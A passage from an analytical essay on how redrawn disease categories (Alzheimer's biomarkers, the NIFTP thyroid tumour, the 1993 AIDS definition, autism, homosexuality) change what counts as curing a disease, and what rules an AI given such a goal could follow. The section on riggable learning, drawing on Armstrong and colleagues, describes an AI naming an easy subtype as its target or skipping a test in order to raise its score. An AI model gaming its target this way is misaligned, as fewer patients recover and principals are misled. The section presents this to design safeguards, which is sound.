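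More data won't settle where to draw the line between high and low risk. *Preclinical Disease or Risk Factor?*, a philosophical analysis, notes that Dubois and other specialists acknowledged in 2016 that this line was a decision, not an objective fact. Their example of high risk was abnormal amyloid together with abnormal tau. Under the 2024 version, a healthy person with amyloid and an abnormal tau result in blood or spinal fluid is usually classed only as at risk.

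The choice makes a large difference to the number of cures counted. On the figures Dubois and colleagues use, about 22 of 100 healthy 65-year-old men with amyloid will develop Alzheimer's dementia, compared with about 13 of 100 similar men without it. Suppose a drug cleared the amyloid from all 100 men in the first group and, optimistically, lowered their risk to that of the second. An AI that counted people who no longer tested positive would report 100 cures, while one that counted dementia cases would report about nine prevented.

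### What removing amyloid achieves

A surrogate marker is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about. Amyloid on a scan is a surrogate for memory and independence. If amyloid also defines the disease, a negative scan looks like a cure, which makes it easy to forget that amyloid is a surrogate.

Jack and colleagues reject that inference. Scans can't reliably detect sparse plaques, so a negative scan doesn't show that a brain is free of them. When patients stopped treatment after a drug had cleared their amyloid, a little of it returned, and they declined about as fast as patients on placebo. The workgroup therefore considers the disease process still active in these patients and says its staging system doesn't show how far the disease has progressed after treatment. An AI that used the 2024 criteria as a test for cure would be misusing them.

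Under the International Working Group's definition, clearing amyloid from a healthy person treats a risk factor, and clearing it from a patient counts as success only if the patient's thinking or daily life benefits. Dubois and colleagues argue that the rival definition by Jack and colleagues would allow a prevention trial to succeed on biomarkers alone. This is an inference, because the criteria from Jack's group don't cover the choice of outcome measures in trials. But the worry is reasonable. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug aducanumab because it removed amyloid, though the evidence that it helped patients was disputed. Its maker discontinued it in 2024.

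Trials offer some support for using amyloid as a surrogate. Jack and colleagues report that, across successful and failed trials of antibodies against amyloid, drugs that removed more of it tended to bring more clinical benefit. But the benefit is modest. In the main trial of donanemab, published in 2023, about three-quarters of treated patients had cleared their amyloid after 18 months. The treated group still declined by an average of 1.7 points on an 18-point scale of thinking and daily function, compared with 2.4 points on placebo. Dubois and colleagues note that gantenerumab at high doses cleared about as much amyloid as aducanumab but did not help patients.

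A newer drug, diranersen, reduces tau instead. *Investigational Alzheimer’s drug slows rate of cognitive decline, study suggests* (Bone, 2026) reports two-year results presented in Boston in November. Patients on the 60-milligram dose declined 38% less on the same 18-point scale than patients who had started on placebo, according to *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026). The difference was 1.09 points, which implies a decline of roughly 1.8 points instead of 2.9. This is encouraging evidence about an outcome that patients notice, but it comes from a mid-stage trial, and the treated patients still got worse. *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs* (Bell, 2026) reported in July that earlier results also left it unclear why higher doses had not worked better.

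There is less evidence on prevention. In a trial reported in 2023, solanezumab slowed the build-up of amyloid in healthy people who already had some, but it didn't slow their decline in thinking. Solanezumab is much worse at removing plaques than the newer antibodies, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from those drugs. TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 is testing one of them, donanemab, in people without symptoms. In September 2026, Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* still described that trial as exploring whether early detection could delay the disease.

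### Guideline panels and their industry ties

Panels of specialists usually decide where a disease begins, and many of their members have worked with companies that sell the treatments. The Alzheimer's Association chose its workgroup to balance academic and industry members, and one person who helped write the 2024 criteria works for the drug company Takeda.

*Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) examined the most recent publications in which panels had reviewed the definitions of 14 common conditions in the United States. Ten of the 16 publications proposed widening a definition, one proposed narrowing one, and the effect of the other five was unclear. Panels widened definitions by creating a "pre-disease", lowering a threshold, or introducing an earlier or different method of diagnosis. None of the publications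 rigorously assessed the harm that a wider definition might do.

Fourteen panels had published their members' interests. On average, 75% of members had ties to drug, device or similar companies, and people with such ties chaired 12 of the panels. The companies with ties to the most members nearly always had a drug for the condition on sale or in development. For example, three makers of blood pressure drugs each had ties to eight of the 11 members of the panel that created "pre-hypertension". On the 2011 panel for Alzheimer's disease, 26 of 46 members had industry ties.

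These figures don't show that the ties caused the widening. Moynihan and colleagues chose conditions partly by how much Americans spend on drugs for them, which makes ties more likely, and they had almost no panels without ties to compare against. On the one panel that narrowed its definition, for anaemia in kidney disease, 15 of the 17 members had ties. Companies also seek out leading experts, so a panel that excluded everyone with ties might lose people who know the disease best.

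A wider definition can also be right. One of the ten came from the panel behind the 2012 universal definition of a heart attack, under which the CommInsure customer would have qualified. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* accepts that earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure can improve patients' health, but warns that treating people with mild problems may do them more harm than good.

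Widening a disease's definition nearly always improves its average outcomes. Suppose 40 of 100 patients die within five years. If doctors widen the definition to add 100 people with a milder condition, two of whom die in that time, the death rate among patients falls from 40% to 21%. Narrowing the definition can have the opposite effect, as when pathologists stopped counting the low-risk thyroid tumour NIFTP as a cancer. Neither change affects the number of deaths in the whole population.

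### An AI that can influence its own target

An AI that searches for disease subtypes could, like these panels, have a direct stake in the result. Programs already propose subtypes. In December 2025, researchers led from University College London described two types of multiple sclerosis in the journal *Brain*. They had analyzed blood tests and brain scans from about 600 people using SuStaIn, a program that groups patients by the order in which signs of disease appear. In one type, a blood marker of nerve damage rises early, while in the other, parts of the brain shrink before the marker rises.

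SuStaIn doesn't treat anyone, so it gains nothing from either grouping. But an AI that both proposed the types and searched for a cure might gain by choosing the first type as its target, simply because a fall in the blood marker would be easy to demonstrate.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse this kind of incentive mathematically. Their agents pursue a reward function, which is like a utility function but scores whole courses of events, and must learn which reward function is right while already acting. In the running example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is worth 10 points and medicine only 1, because success in banking is easier. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can get the easier goal by asking the mother.

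A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change the reward function it should expect, on average, to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts that the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments μ

Here R is a reward function and h is the history of what the agent has done and seen. The history changes P(μ | h), the agent's beliefs about which environment μ it is in. But P(R | μ), the probability that R is right in a given environment, doesn't depend on what the agent did. If the two parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one only reveals their shared answer.

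In a middle case, the parents may disagree and the child has no idea what either will say. The child can't steer towards banking, since both parents are equally likely to recommend it, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's career still depends on which one it asked. An AI that could consult either of two expert panels without knowing their views would be in the same position.

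Suppose an AI has 1,000 patients with a disease and proposes splitting it into two subtypes, an easy form with 200 patients and a hard form with 800. The AI has the resources to work on only one. Its principal has agreed to accept whichever form the AI names as the core disease, and to judge the AI by the share of patients with that form it cures.

| Form the AI names as the core disease | Share of that group cured | People cured | Share of all 1,000 cured |
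|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 180 | 18% |
| Hard | 40% | 320 | 32% |

This arrangement is riggable, because the AI's proposal determines its reward function. An AI that wanted the highest score would name the easy form as the core disease, and 140 fewer people would recover. It could do this without lying, since both subtypes could be real. If the principal had said in advance that the core disease was whichever form caused more deaths, and someone else drew the boundary between the forms, the AI could find out which form was its target but couldn't influence the choice.

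Armstrong and colleagues show that riggable agents may even give up reward to get an easier goal. If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career it ends up with, it still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point it would get as a doctor.

They also trained simple agents on a small grid, where an agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent had learned what would happen if it asked. It went straight to the money without asking either parent. Until it asked, it counted the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it expected 4.9 points. Judged by the answer its parents would have given, it scored −0.1. Similarly, an AI would have a reason not to run a genetic test if it expected the test to show that most of its patients had the hard form.

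These agents are far simpler than current AI systems and are designed to maximise the learned reward. A language model told to cure a disease may not behave that way. Still, the example applies to any AI that tries to raise its score and can influence how the principal calculates it.

### Ways to protect the measure

Armstrong and colleagues compare instructions for an agent whose reward function is written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to follow whatever somebody wrote an hour ago can't influence its goal, but one told to follow whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time can write the goal itself. An agent told to follow what somebody would have written if nobody had switched it on can't influence its goal either, because nothing it writes changes what that person would have written.

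The medical equivalent of the first instruction is to fix the outcome measure before the AI starts work. This prevents rigging but also preserves mistakes, such as CommInsure's troponin threshold. The equivalent of the third is to use the classification that specialists would have adopted without the AI's help. The category could then keep up with other people's science, but nobody can observe that classification, so someone would have to estimate it. More generally, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. A principal who wants to be able to correct the AI's target therefore has to accept some risk of rigging.

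Another remedy is to score the AI on everyone who was in the category at the start. In the example with two subtypes, this makes the hard form the better choice, by 32% to 18%, and no relabelling can change the result. The principal should count survival from a fixed date rather than from diagnosis, because of the zero-time shift that Feinstein and his colleagues found. New patients aren't on the original list, but doctors can classify them under both the old and new criteria. A score for the whole group can also hide harm to a minority, as the average did in the IPASS lung cancer trial, so the AI should also report a score for each part.

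Outcomes that patients notice, such as survival, pain and the ability to live independently, don't depend on labels, but they can take a long time to measure. A healthy person with amyloid may take decades to develop symptoms, if they ever do, and Dubois and colleagues expect this delay to make relying on biomarkers more tempting. A surrogate measure is a sensible substitute once researchers have shown that changing it reliably helps patients. They have such evidence for hepatitis C but nothing comparable for amyloid. Doctors count a hepatitis C patient as cured if they find no virus twelve weeks after treatment, because the virus seldom comes back and these patients have fewer liver cancers and deaths.

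The last remedy is to have a separate body define the category, so that the AI can propose a split but not approve it. The 2013 findings suggest that a separate body isn't necessarily disinterested. Moynihan and colleagues cite advice from the US Institute of Medicine that members with conflicts of interest should be a minority on a panel and that the chair should have none. For a panel reviewing an AI's proposals, that would mean limiting the number of members who gain if the AI appears to succeed. The panel would also need evidence not chosen by the AI, such as data from patients at a hospital outside the project. Even then, the panel could be slow, or wrong about the disease.

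When an AI is told to cure a disease, the best default is probably to measure outcomes that patients notice, across the whole original group. This protects against relabelling even when the panel makes a mistake, and the AI can still use new subtypes to choose treatments. If the panel later accepts the two subtypes in the example, the AI can report on each, but the principal should still ask how many of the first 1,000 patients are well.

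## What patients gain and lose when a category is redrawn

A principal can learn most of what it needs to know about a cure by asking how many of the first 1,000 patients are well. But patients can have other things at stake in a diagnosis. It guides their treatment and may give them access to services and benefits, such as a disability payment or extra help at school. It can also frighten them, or lead employers and neighbours to shun them. Some people come to see a diagnosis as part of who they are, and make friends through it.

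When doctors redraw a category, four patient interests can conflict: effective treatment, access to services and benefits, freedom from stigma and fear, and identity. An AI that checked only whether everyone still got the right treatment would miss the other three.

### A tumour that stopped being a cancer

In 2016, pathologists stopped classing one type of thyroid tumour as a cancer. Its cells have nuclei like those of papillary thyroid cancer, but the tumour has a capsule or a clear edge and hasn't grown through it. In *Nomenclature revision for encapsulated follicular variant of papillary thyroid carcinoma* (2016), Nikiforov, Seethala and colleagues looked back at 109 patients with such tumours and 101 whose tumours had invaded the capsule or beyond. After a median of 13 years, all 109 patients with non-invasive tumours were alive with no sign of disease. Of the 101 patients with invasive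 tumours, 12 had an adverse event. The cancer spread to distant organs in five of those 12, and two of the five died.

Aggressive treatment can't explain the good results in the non-invasive group. None of those patients had radioactive iodine, which doctors use to destroy leftover thyroid tissue, and 67 had only one lobe of the gland removed. But with only 109 patients, the group would show no cases about one time in twenty even if 2.7% of these tumours eventually caused trouble. The group also included only patients with at least ten years of follow-up, so the study may have missed those who died sooner.

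Titus (2016) describes the Boston meeting that chose the new name. The organisers had invited a psychiatrist, Guy Maytal, whose talk on how the word "cancer" affects patients persuaded many of the experts to avoid it. With half an hour left, the group settled on "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP.

The new name can spare a patient a second operation to remove the rest of the thyroid, as well as radioactive iodine and years of close monitoring. One patient at the University of Michigan was thrilled to have a justifiable reason to refuse the operation and the radioactive iodine. In a 2022 cost analysis, Mehta and colleagues estimated that managing the tumour as NIFTP saved $3,883 per patient over five years and added 0.03 quality-adjusted life years, or about 11 days of full health. These figures come from a simulation, and three of the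 researchers had worked on the 2016 study. The benefit also depends on how doctors treated the tumour before. Gerard Doherty, a surgeon in Boston, called the change "a tempest in a teapot" and told Titus that removing one lobe had been the usual treatment for decades.

Patients with an older diagnosis gained less. Some asked pathologists to look at their slides again, and Virginia LiVolsi, who had worked on the study, refused the one request she had received by May 2016. One practical reason to refuse is that the stored samples may not be enough, because a pathologist must examine the whole capsule to rule out invasion and earlier standards didn't require that. Nikiforov's hospital agreed to review old cases on request, but he stressed that the original diagnoses weren't errors. Of two people with identical tumours, one can therefore have a history of cancer and the other not. The person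 without a cancer diagnosis may be less frightened, but might also get nothing from an insurance policy that pays only for cancer.

A new name doesn't reduce patients' fear if doctors don't use it. *Synchronous Differentiated Thyroid Carcinoma in Non-Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm* (Dobrinja, Mastronardi and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,185 patients who had surgery at 22 centres between 2017 and 2023. For 491 patients, the stored pathology report didn't mention NIFTP and used older terms, most often the name of the cancer. Many of these patients had presumably heard that they had cancer, even though experts had dropped that word years earlier.

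Later studies raise some doubt about how harmless the tumour is. *Noninvasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm with Papillary-like Nuclear Features (NIFTP)* reviews a French and Swiss study that found no recurrence or spread to lymph nodes in 363 patients over a median of five years. But in a Canadian series of 102 patients, the tumour had spread to lymph nodes in five and to a distant site in one. The Canadian pathologists had used the original criteria, which allowed a few papillae, the finger-like growths typical of papillary cancer. *Noninvasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm With Papillary-Like Nuclear Features* explains that Nikiforov and others proposed in 2018 to exclude any tumour with well-formed papillae. *Bone metastasis from noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features (NIFTP)* describes the second reported case of spread to bone and urges caution about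 assuming a benign outcome.

Tightening the criteria is sensible, but it makes the claim that NIFTP is harmless partly true by definition. Whenever a tumour with some feature spreads, pathologists can exclude tumours with that feature from the category, and those that remain will look safer.

The claim also applies only to tumours that surgeons have removed. According to the American Thyroid Association's *NIFTP*, an untreated tumour may eventually invade and spread, and patients should still see a specialist at least once a year. Doctors also can't identify NIFTP before surgery. *Preoperative assessment of NIFTP clinicopathological characteristics and its impact on avoiding overtreatment* notes that a needle biopsy can't show whether the tumour has grown through its capsule. Pathologists can freeze and examine tissue during the operation, but *Current Evidence, Selective Indications, and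 the Role of Lymph-Node Assessment* explains that freezing distorts the capsule and blurs the nuclei. About one in twenty of the patients Dobrinja and colleagues studied also had a true cancer, usually tiny, elsewhere in the gland. No combination of tests before surgery reliably predicted which patients did.

An AI told to cure thyroid cancer would therefore have to treat these patients before it could learn that they were outside its target. If it counted only cancers cured, it would remove them from its total just after helping them.

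### The 1993 definition of AIDS

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys immune cells. In the 1980s the CDC counted a person with HIV as an AIDS case if they had any of a list of severe illnesses, most of which doctors had first observed in gay men. The list was for tracking the epidemic, but the US Social Security Administration also relied on it when deciding claims for disability benefits.

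Women with HIV often had illnesses that weren't on the list. *Litigating Risk*, a history of their campaign, describes a 23-year-old in Manhattan whom it calls Sandra. She had HIV, repeated pelvic infections, weight loss, vomiting and a weakened immune system. The agency turned her down twice on paper and again after a hearing. Her two children were in foster care because she couldn't afford better housing. In October 1990 the lawyer Terry McGovern sued on behalf of Sandra and others, and hundreds of people protested in Washington.

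The protesters wanted the CDC to add the gynaecological illnesses to its list. CDC officials objected that many women without HIV also get these illnesses, so counting them would produce false positives and blur the trends the definition was meant to measure. They also said benefits weren't their responsibility, and they had repeatedly asked the Social Security Administration to stop using the definition. Campaigners replied that the CDC had listed men's illnesses early in the epidemic on little evidence and was now holding women to a higher standard.

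Both sides had a point, because the same definition had to be narrow and stable enough for researchers to track an epidemic, and broad enough to include a sick woman who couldn't work.

From January 1993 the CDC counted anyone with HIV who had fewer than 200 CD4 cells (the immune cells that the virus attacks) per microlitre of blood. It also added lung tuberculosis, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer. The CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults* gives the effect on reported cases:

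| People aged 13 or over | 1992 | 1993 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6,571 | 16,514 | 151% |
| Men | 42,445 | 86,986 | 105% |
| All | 49,016 | 103,500 | 111% |

Cases under the old criteria fell by 2%, so the wider definition accounts for the whole increase. Much of the increase was a backlog. Of the people reported in 1993, 56% had been diagnosed in an earlier year, and quarterly reports fell from 33,875 at the start of the year to 18,957 at the end.

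Cervical cancer, the campaign's best-known demand, added only 151 cases, while a low CD4 count alone added 50,061. There were still reasons to list it. James Curran, who led the CDC's work on AIDS, said listing a gynaecological disease would send a message to doctors, many of whom were uncomfortable doing pelvic examinations. Campaigners also doubted that a blood test would be enough, because doctors seldom ordered it for women they didn't suspect of having HIV.

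The larger change for benefits came from the Social Security Administration's *Federal Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance; Determining Disability and Blindness* (1993), which set out separate criteria for HIV. In it, the agency noted that the CDC had never intended its definition to decide who was disabled, and told officials to consider gynaecological conditions when judging how ill a woman was. According to *Litigating Risk*, the agency went further than the CDC by listing pelvic inflammatory disease. The agency's *S.P. v. Chater* (1996) explains to staff a settlement that allowed people in New York who had lost HIV claims between July 1990 and July 1993 to have them decided again under the new rules.

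The agency said it had told officials since the 1980s not to limit benefits to people with AIDS, but the plaintiffs' experience suggests that this advice hadn't worked well. Their lawyers told the court that almost every plaintiff was eventually found disabled from the date she applied, after waiting one to five years for the money.

Widening the definition could also harm patients. Someone with HIV and a CD4 count of 190 who felt well in December 1992 could have an AIDS diagnosis a month later, when the word terrified people and no treatment could control the virus for long. Yet Katrina Haslip wanted the diagnosis. She had organised women with HIV in prison, and her own CD4 count had been 47 in 1990. "I am, and have been, a woman with AIDS," she told the *New York Times* when the CDC announced the change. The CDC never counted her because she died about a month before the change took effect.

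### Asperger's syndrome and the autism spectrum

Haslip wanted to belong to a category that excluded her, but many people with Asperger's syndrome already had a category and lost it in May 2013, when the fifth edition of the DSM removed the diagnosis. Doctors had used it for people with autistic traits who had learned to speak at the usual age and had no intellectual disability. The new manual merged Asperger's syndrome into autism spectrum disorder, along with autistic disorder and "pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified" (PDD-NOS), a leftover category for people who didn't meet the criteria for either of the other two.

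The old boundaries had been unreliable. In 2012 the psychologist Catherine Lord and her colleagues compared the diagnoses of 2,102 children and teenagers at 12 university clinics that used the same standard tests. Which of the three labels a child received depended more on the clinic than on anything the researchers measured about the child.

Families worried that the new criteria were too strict and that people would lose their diagnosis altogether, along with the services attached to it. Early studies disagreed about how many would. James McPartland, Brian Reichow and Fred Volkmar (2012) applied the draft criteria to records of 657 people with one of the old diagnoses. Young Shin Kim and colleagues (2014) applied the final criteria to schoolchildren in South Korea. The table shows the share who would still have qualified:

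| Old diagnosis | McPartland and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic disorder | 76% | 99% |
| Asperger's | 25% | 92% |
| PDD-NOS | 28% | 63% |

The Korean figures are probably closer to what happened in clinics. McPartland and his colleagues used records from the early 1990s, when there was no reason to note some behaviours that the new criteria count, such as unusual reactions to sounds or textures. Another 2012 study found that 91% of more than 4,000 American children would keep a diagnosis. But people with PDD-NOS did worst or nearly worst in both columns. Most of the Korean children in that group who lost their diagnosis met the criteria for a new condition, social communication disorder, which had no established treatment and no guarantee of the same services.

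The manual includes a note that anyone with a "well-established" diagnosis under the old edition should receive the new diagnosis. Like New Mexico's insurance law, the note protected people who already had a diagnosis, but not a child with the same difficulties who first saw a doctor in 2014.

Access to services also improved for some people. Some American agencies had offered services for autism but not for Asperger's, and a single diagnosis made that distinction harder to defend. Ari Ne'eman, a founder of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, supported the merger partly for this reason. He had an Asperger's diagnosis but said he identified with the whole spectrum.

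Others felt they were losing something. Many called themselves "Aspies" and had met their friends through groups with that name. The psychologist David Giles studied reactions in online forums, and the title of his 2014 paper, "DSM-V is taking away our identity", quotes a forum member. Some also feared the stigma of the word "autism", an uncomfortable argument because it amounts to wanting distance from people with greater disabilities. The old name later acquired its own stigma, when the historian Herwig Czech published evidence in 2018 that Hans Asperger had sent disabled children to a Vienna clinic where staff killed patients. Some people then stopped using the name.

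An AI can avoid telling a man who has called himself an Aspie for twenty years that no such thing exists, even though it can't restore the name doctors have dropped. The merger changed how doctors classify him but gave him no reason to leave his friends.

### Dividing the spectrum again

Autism spectrum disorder now covers both a lawyer who finds parties exhausting and an adult who doesn't speak and needs someone nearby day and night. In 2021 a *Lancet* commission proposed the term "profound autism" for people who need constant access to a carer and who either have an IQ below 50 or speak very little. The commission intended the term for planning and research, not as a new diagnosis, and advised against using it for young children. A 2023 American study used a similar definition that didn't require a need for constant care, and found that about 27% of eight-year-olds with autism met it.

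The main argument for the term "profound autism" is that the people it describes are overlooked within the larger category. In autism studies published in specialist journals in 2016, about 94% of the autistic participants had no intellectual disability, although perhaps a third or more of autistic people have one. Researchers find it easier to enrol people who can fill in a questionnaire. A treatment tested on such a sample could fail everyone with profound autism without the average result showing it.

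Critics, including many autistic people, reply that the DSM already lets doctors record intellectual disability, language and the level of support a person needs. IQ tests are unreliable for people who can't speak. Critics also worry that a child labelled with profound autism may get less teaching because adults expect little. An autistic person just outside the category may lose help because their autism isn't considered profound. This last worry seems the most serious, because any threshold creates it. It supports funding services according to need, but it doesn't answer the complaint about research. Scientists could report results for people with profound autism without any agency using the term to decide who gets a carer.

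Two studies in 2025 divided the spectrum in other ways. Aviya Litman, Natalie Sauerwald and colleagues analysed more than 230 traits in 5,392 autistic children and found four groups:

| Group | Share | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Social and behavioural | 37% | No developmental delay; often anxiety, depression or attention problems |
| Moderate challenges | 34% | Milder difficulties; no developmental delay |
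| Mixed, with developmental delay | 19% | Late walking or talking; usually little anxiety or depression |
| Broadly affected | 10% | Severe difficulties of nearly every kind |

The groups also differed genetically. Gene-damaging mutations that neither parent carried were most common in the broadly affected group. The second study, by Xinhe Zhang, Varun Warrier and colleagues, found that people diagnosed in early childhood and people diagnosed later have partly different genetic profiles. Both findings describe averages, and neither lets a doctor use a genetic test to place an individual child in a group.

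None of the four groups is the same as profound autism. The commission defined that category by how much care people need, whereas Litman and her colleagues used a computer to find traits that occur together. An AI looking for mechanisms would have good reason to start from the four groups, but one planning residential care would do better with the commission's category. An AI could not learn from either classification whether the people in it want to be cured.

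### Whether a cure was the right aim

In December 1973 the trustees of the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove homosexuality from the DSM, its manual of mental disorders. Some psychiatrists had treated it with electric shocks or drugs that caused nausea. Employers and immigration officials had cited the diagnosis as a reason to reject gay people. Opponents forced a vote of the membership in 1974, and 58% of those who voted supported the trustees.

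Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the change, argued that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair a person's ability to function socially. Many gay people were content and functioned well, so homosexuality in itself didn't qualify. Irving Bieber, a psychoanalyst, answered that homosexuality was an impairment because gay men couldn't function heterosexually. Bieber was assuming what he needed to prove, that people who don't want heterosexual relationships are worse off without them.

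An AI told in 1970 to "cure homosexuality" would have had a clear target, but in 1973 the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder. The renamed thyroid tumour also left its disease category, but for a very different reason. Doctors still remove the tumour, whereas psychiatrists who accepted the 1973 change thought homosexuality had never been a disease.

The case suggests that an instruction to cure a condition applies only if the condition harms the people who have it, because to cure people is to rid them of something that harms them. If it doesn't harm them, the instruction lapses, as an order to rescue a ship's passengers would if the ship were safe in harbour. The AI has then neither succeeded nor failed, and if it had reported millions of cures on the day of the vote, it would have been claiming credit for the correction of a mistake.

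A healthy carrier of typhoid is a problem for this argument. The bacteria don't harm the carrier, but doctors have good reason to eliminate the bacteria because they can kill other people. So harm to the patient isn't the only possible reason for treatment. The argument still holds if the principal says whom the cure is meant to protect, but an AI should be wary of claims that a condition harms society, because people also said that about homosexuality.

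It is also hard to say who should judge whether a condition is harmful. In 1970 an AI that deferred to most psychiatrists would have concluded that homosexuality was harmful. Their evidence came largely from patients and prisoners, who were more likely than other gay people to be unhappy. In a 1957 study, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave personality tests to 30 gay men who weren't in therapy and 30 similar heterosexual men. Experts who didn't know which results came from which group couldn't reliably pick out the gay men, and rated the two groups as about equally well adjusted. An AI could have found that study and also asked gay people who had never seen a psychiatrist.

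Autism is a harder case, because many autistic people do suffer and they disagree about the cause. In his 1993 essay *Don't Mourn for Us*, the autistic writer Jim Sinclair told parents that autism affects a child's every experience and thought. There is no normal child hidden behind it, he argued, so a parent who wishes it away is wishing for a different child. On this view, other people cause much of the harm, through bullying, noisy workplaces and therapies that train children to hide what they feel.

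Many parents of severely affected children find this hard to accept. Their child may bite through his own skin, have seizures, or be in pain and unable to say where. Being treated more kindly by others wouldn't stop the seizures. Some of these parents want a cure and resent hearing from articulate adults that autism is a difference to celebrate. In 2016 Autism Speaks, a large American charity, removed "cure" from its mission statement, which pleased some of its critics but disappointed some of the families it was founded to help.

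The two sides of the debate over curing autism are often describing different people, but severity doesn't fully predict which side someone takes. Some autistic people who don't speak have typed that they oppose a cure. Jonathan Mitchell, an autistic writer who speaks fluently, has said for years that he wants one because he has lost jobs and relationships to autism.

Mitchell says that autism harms him, so the instruction to cure it still applies in his case, however many others reject it. Whether an aim to cure has lapsed must therefore be decided for each patient, and one group's contentment can't decide it for everyone with the same diagnosis.

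But a miserable gay man who asked a psychiatrist to change him in 1974 would also have said that his condition harmed him. The DSM kept a diagnosis for him, "sexual orientation disturbance", and a version of it lasted until 1987. His distress probably owed much more than Mitchell's to how others treated people like him, and would have eased among people who accepted him. That difference isn't decisive, since he had to live in 1974, and Mitchell might also be happier among kinder employers.

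The stronger reason for refusing him is that no treatment worked. In 2003 Spitzer himself published interviews with 200 people who said that therapy had changed their orientation. In 2009 a task force of the American Psychological Association found that efforts to change orientation were unlikely to succeed and could cause harm. Spitzer withdrew his conclusion in 2012, admitting that he could not tell whether the accounts were true, and apologised to gay people who had wasted time on such therapy.

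Suppose, though, that a safe pill could have changed him. Many people would say a well-informed adult may take it. Others would worry about the pressure this would put on gay people who were happy as they were. Either way, the case for giving it to him would rest on his own request. The goal "cure homosexuality" would not strengthen that case or give the AI a reason to offer the pill to anyone else.

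A patient's wish for treatment isn't always enough to justify it. A woman with NIFTP may be so frightened that she asks a surgeon to remove the rest of her thyroid. The operation would carry risks and probably leave her on hormone tablets for life, so a good doctor would first try to explain why the tumour no longer threatens her.

Young children can't make the request. For a three-year-old with autism and epilepsy, an AI can look for treatments for the seizures, pain and self-injury without deciding whether autism itself needs a cure, and nearly everyone on both sides would welcome those treatments. This doesn't cover the most contested case, a treatment in infancy that would prevent profound autism. The child would probably gain speech and independence. If Sinclair is right, he would also grow up to be someone quite different, and nobody could ask him beforehand which he would prefer.

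## Rules an AI could follow when its target splits

An AI can usually ask its principal what an instruction was meant to cover, whereas nobody can ask an infant which life he would prefer. But asking takes up the principal's time, and an AI that asked about every patient would get little done. It needs a rule for which cases to decide itself and which to raise with its principal.

There are six fairly simple candidate rules. Each applies when the principal gave the instruction "cure X" on a known date and doctors have since split X.

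1. Keep the old definition: count everyone who would meet the case definition in force on the date of the instruction, using the tests of that date.
2. Follow the current official definition: count everyone who meets the definition that a named body, such as WHO, now publishes for X.
3. Extend the goal to every part: count everyone in each category that now holds some of the people who used to have X, and value a cure equally in all of them.
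4. Pursue the part nearest the original examples: find the patients the principal had in mind, see which new category holds most of them, and count only that category.
5. Infer the purpose and serve it: work out what the principal hoped to achieve, and count whoever has to get better for that to happen, whatever their diagnosis.
6. Stop and ask: do no further work on the goal until the principal has said whom to count.

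Each rule does well on some of the earlier cases and badly on others:

| Rule | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition | People with hepatitis C stay in the 1985 target | The CommInsure customer gets no payout |
| Current definition | The CommInsure customer gets his payout | "Non-A, non-B hepatitis" covers nobody |
| Every part | People with cystic fibrosis who make no CFTR protein still count | People with the GCK mutation count as patients to cure |
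| Nearest part | A foundation for transfusion patients pursues hepatitis C | Women with HIV stay off a list based on men's illnesses |
| Purpose | Francis Jackson's money goes to freed people | A tuberculosis charity ends up working on strokes |
| Stop and ask | The foundation decides whether to help people with hepatitis E | A child on the wrong dose of insulin waits for a reply |

An AI that keeps using an old definition also keeps its mistakes. The current definition may correct them, but it can also disappear, or triple the size of the target within a month, as happened with gestational diabetes. The AI also has to choose whose current definition to follow. In October 2026, it would have recognised type 5 diabetes if it followed the IDF, but not if it followed WHO.

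If the AI counts every part of the split category, it abandons no one, but it also has no way to drop people who turn out to need no cure. If it goes by the original examples, the result depends heavily on which examples it finds, as with the transfusion patients and the patients in Delhi.

Most people would want a trusted colleague to serve the purpose behind a goal, but an AI can describe that purpose as broadly as it likes. The hepatitis foundation may have wanted to make transfusions safe, but it presumably also wanted to reduce suffering, and an AI that served the second aim might spend the money on mosquito nets. If the AI's success depends on which purpose it infers, the learning process is also riggable, meaning that the AI can steer what it infers.

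### A mixed rule

The rules disagree less than the table suggests. If the foundation's first patients came from transfusion wards, every rule that gives the AI a target includes people with hepatitis C. The AI can therefore work on hepatitis C while the question of hepatitis E is still open. That suggests a mixed rule with four instructions:

- Act first on whatever all the plausible readings share.
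- Keep other steps reversible.
- Report the split, the definition in use and the number of people it leaves out.
- Ask when a wrong guess would cost more than the question.

The first instruction is limited to "plausible" readings because if the AI respected every conceivable reading, the readings would share almost nothing. Somebody could, for example, read "hepatitis" as meaning only the patients of one ward. The AI should drop any reading that nothing in the principal's records or circumstances supports, though it can misjudge this.

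The fourth instruction is a simple calculation. Let p be the chance that the AI has misread the instruction, L the loss if it has, and c the cost of asking. Assuming that the principal can answer, the AI should ask if

p × L > c

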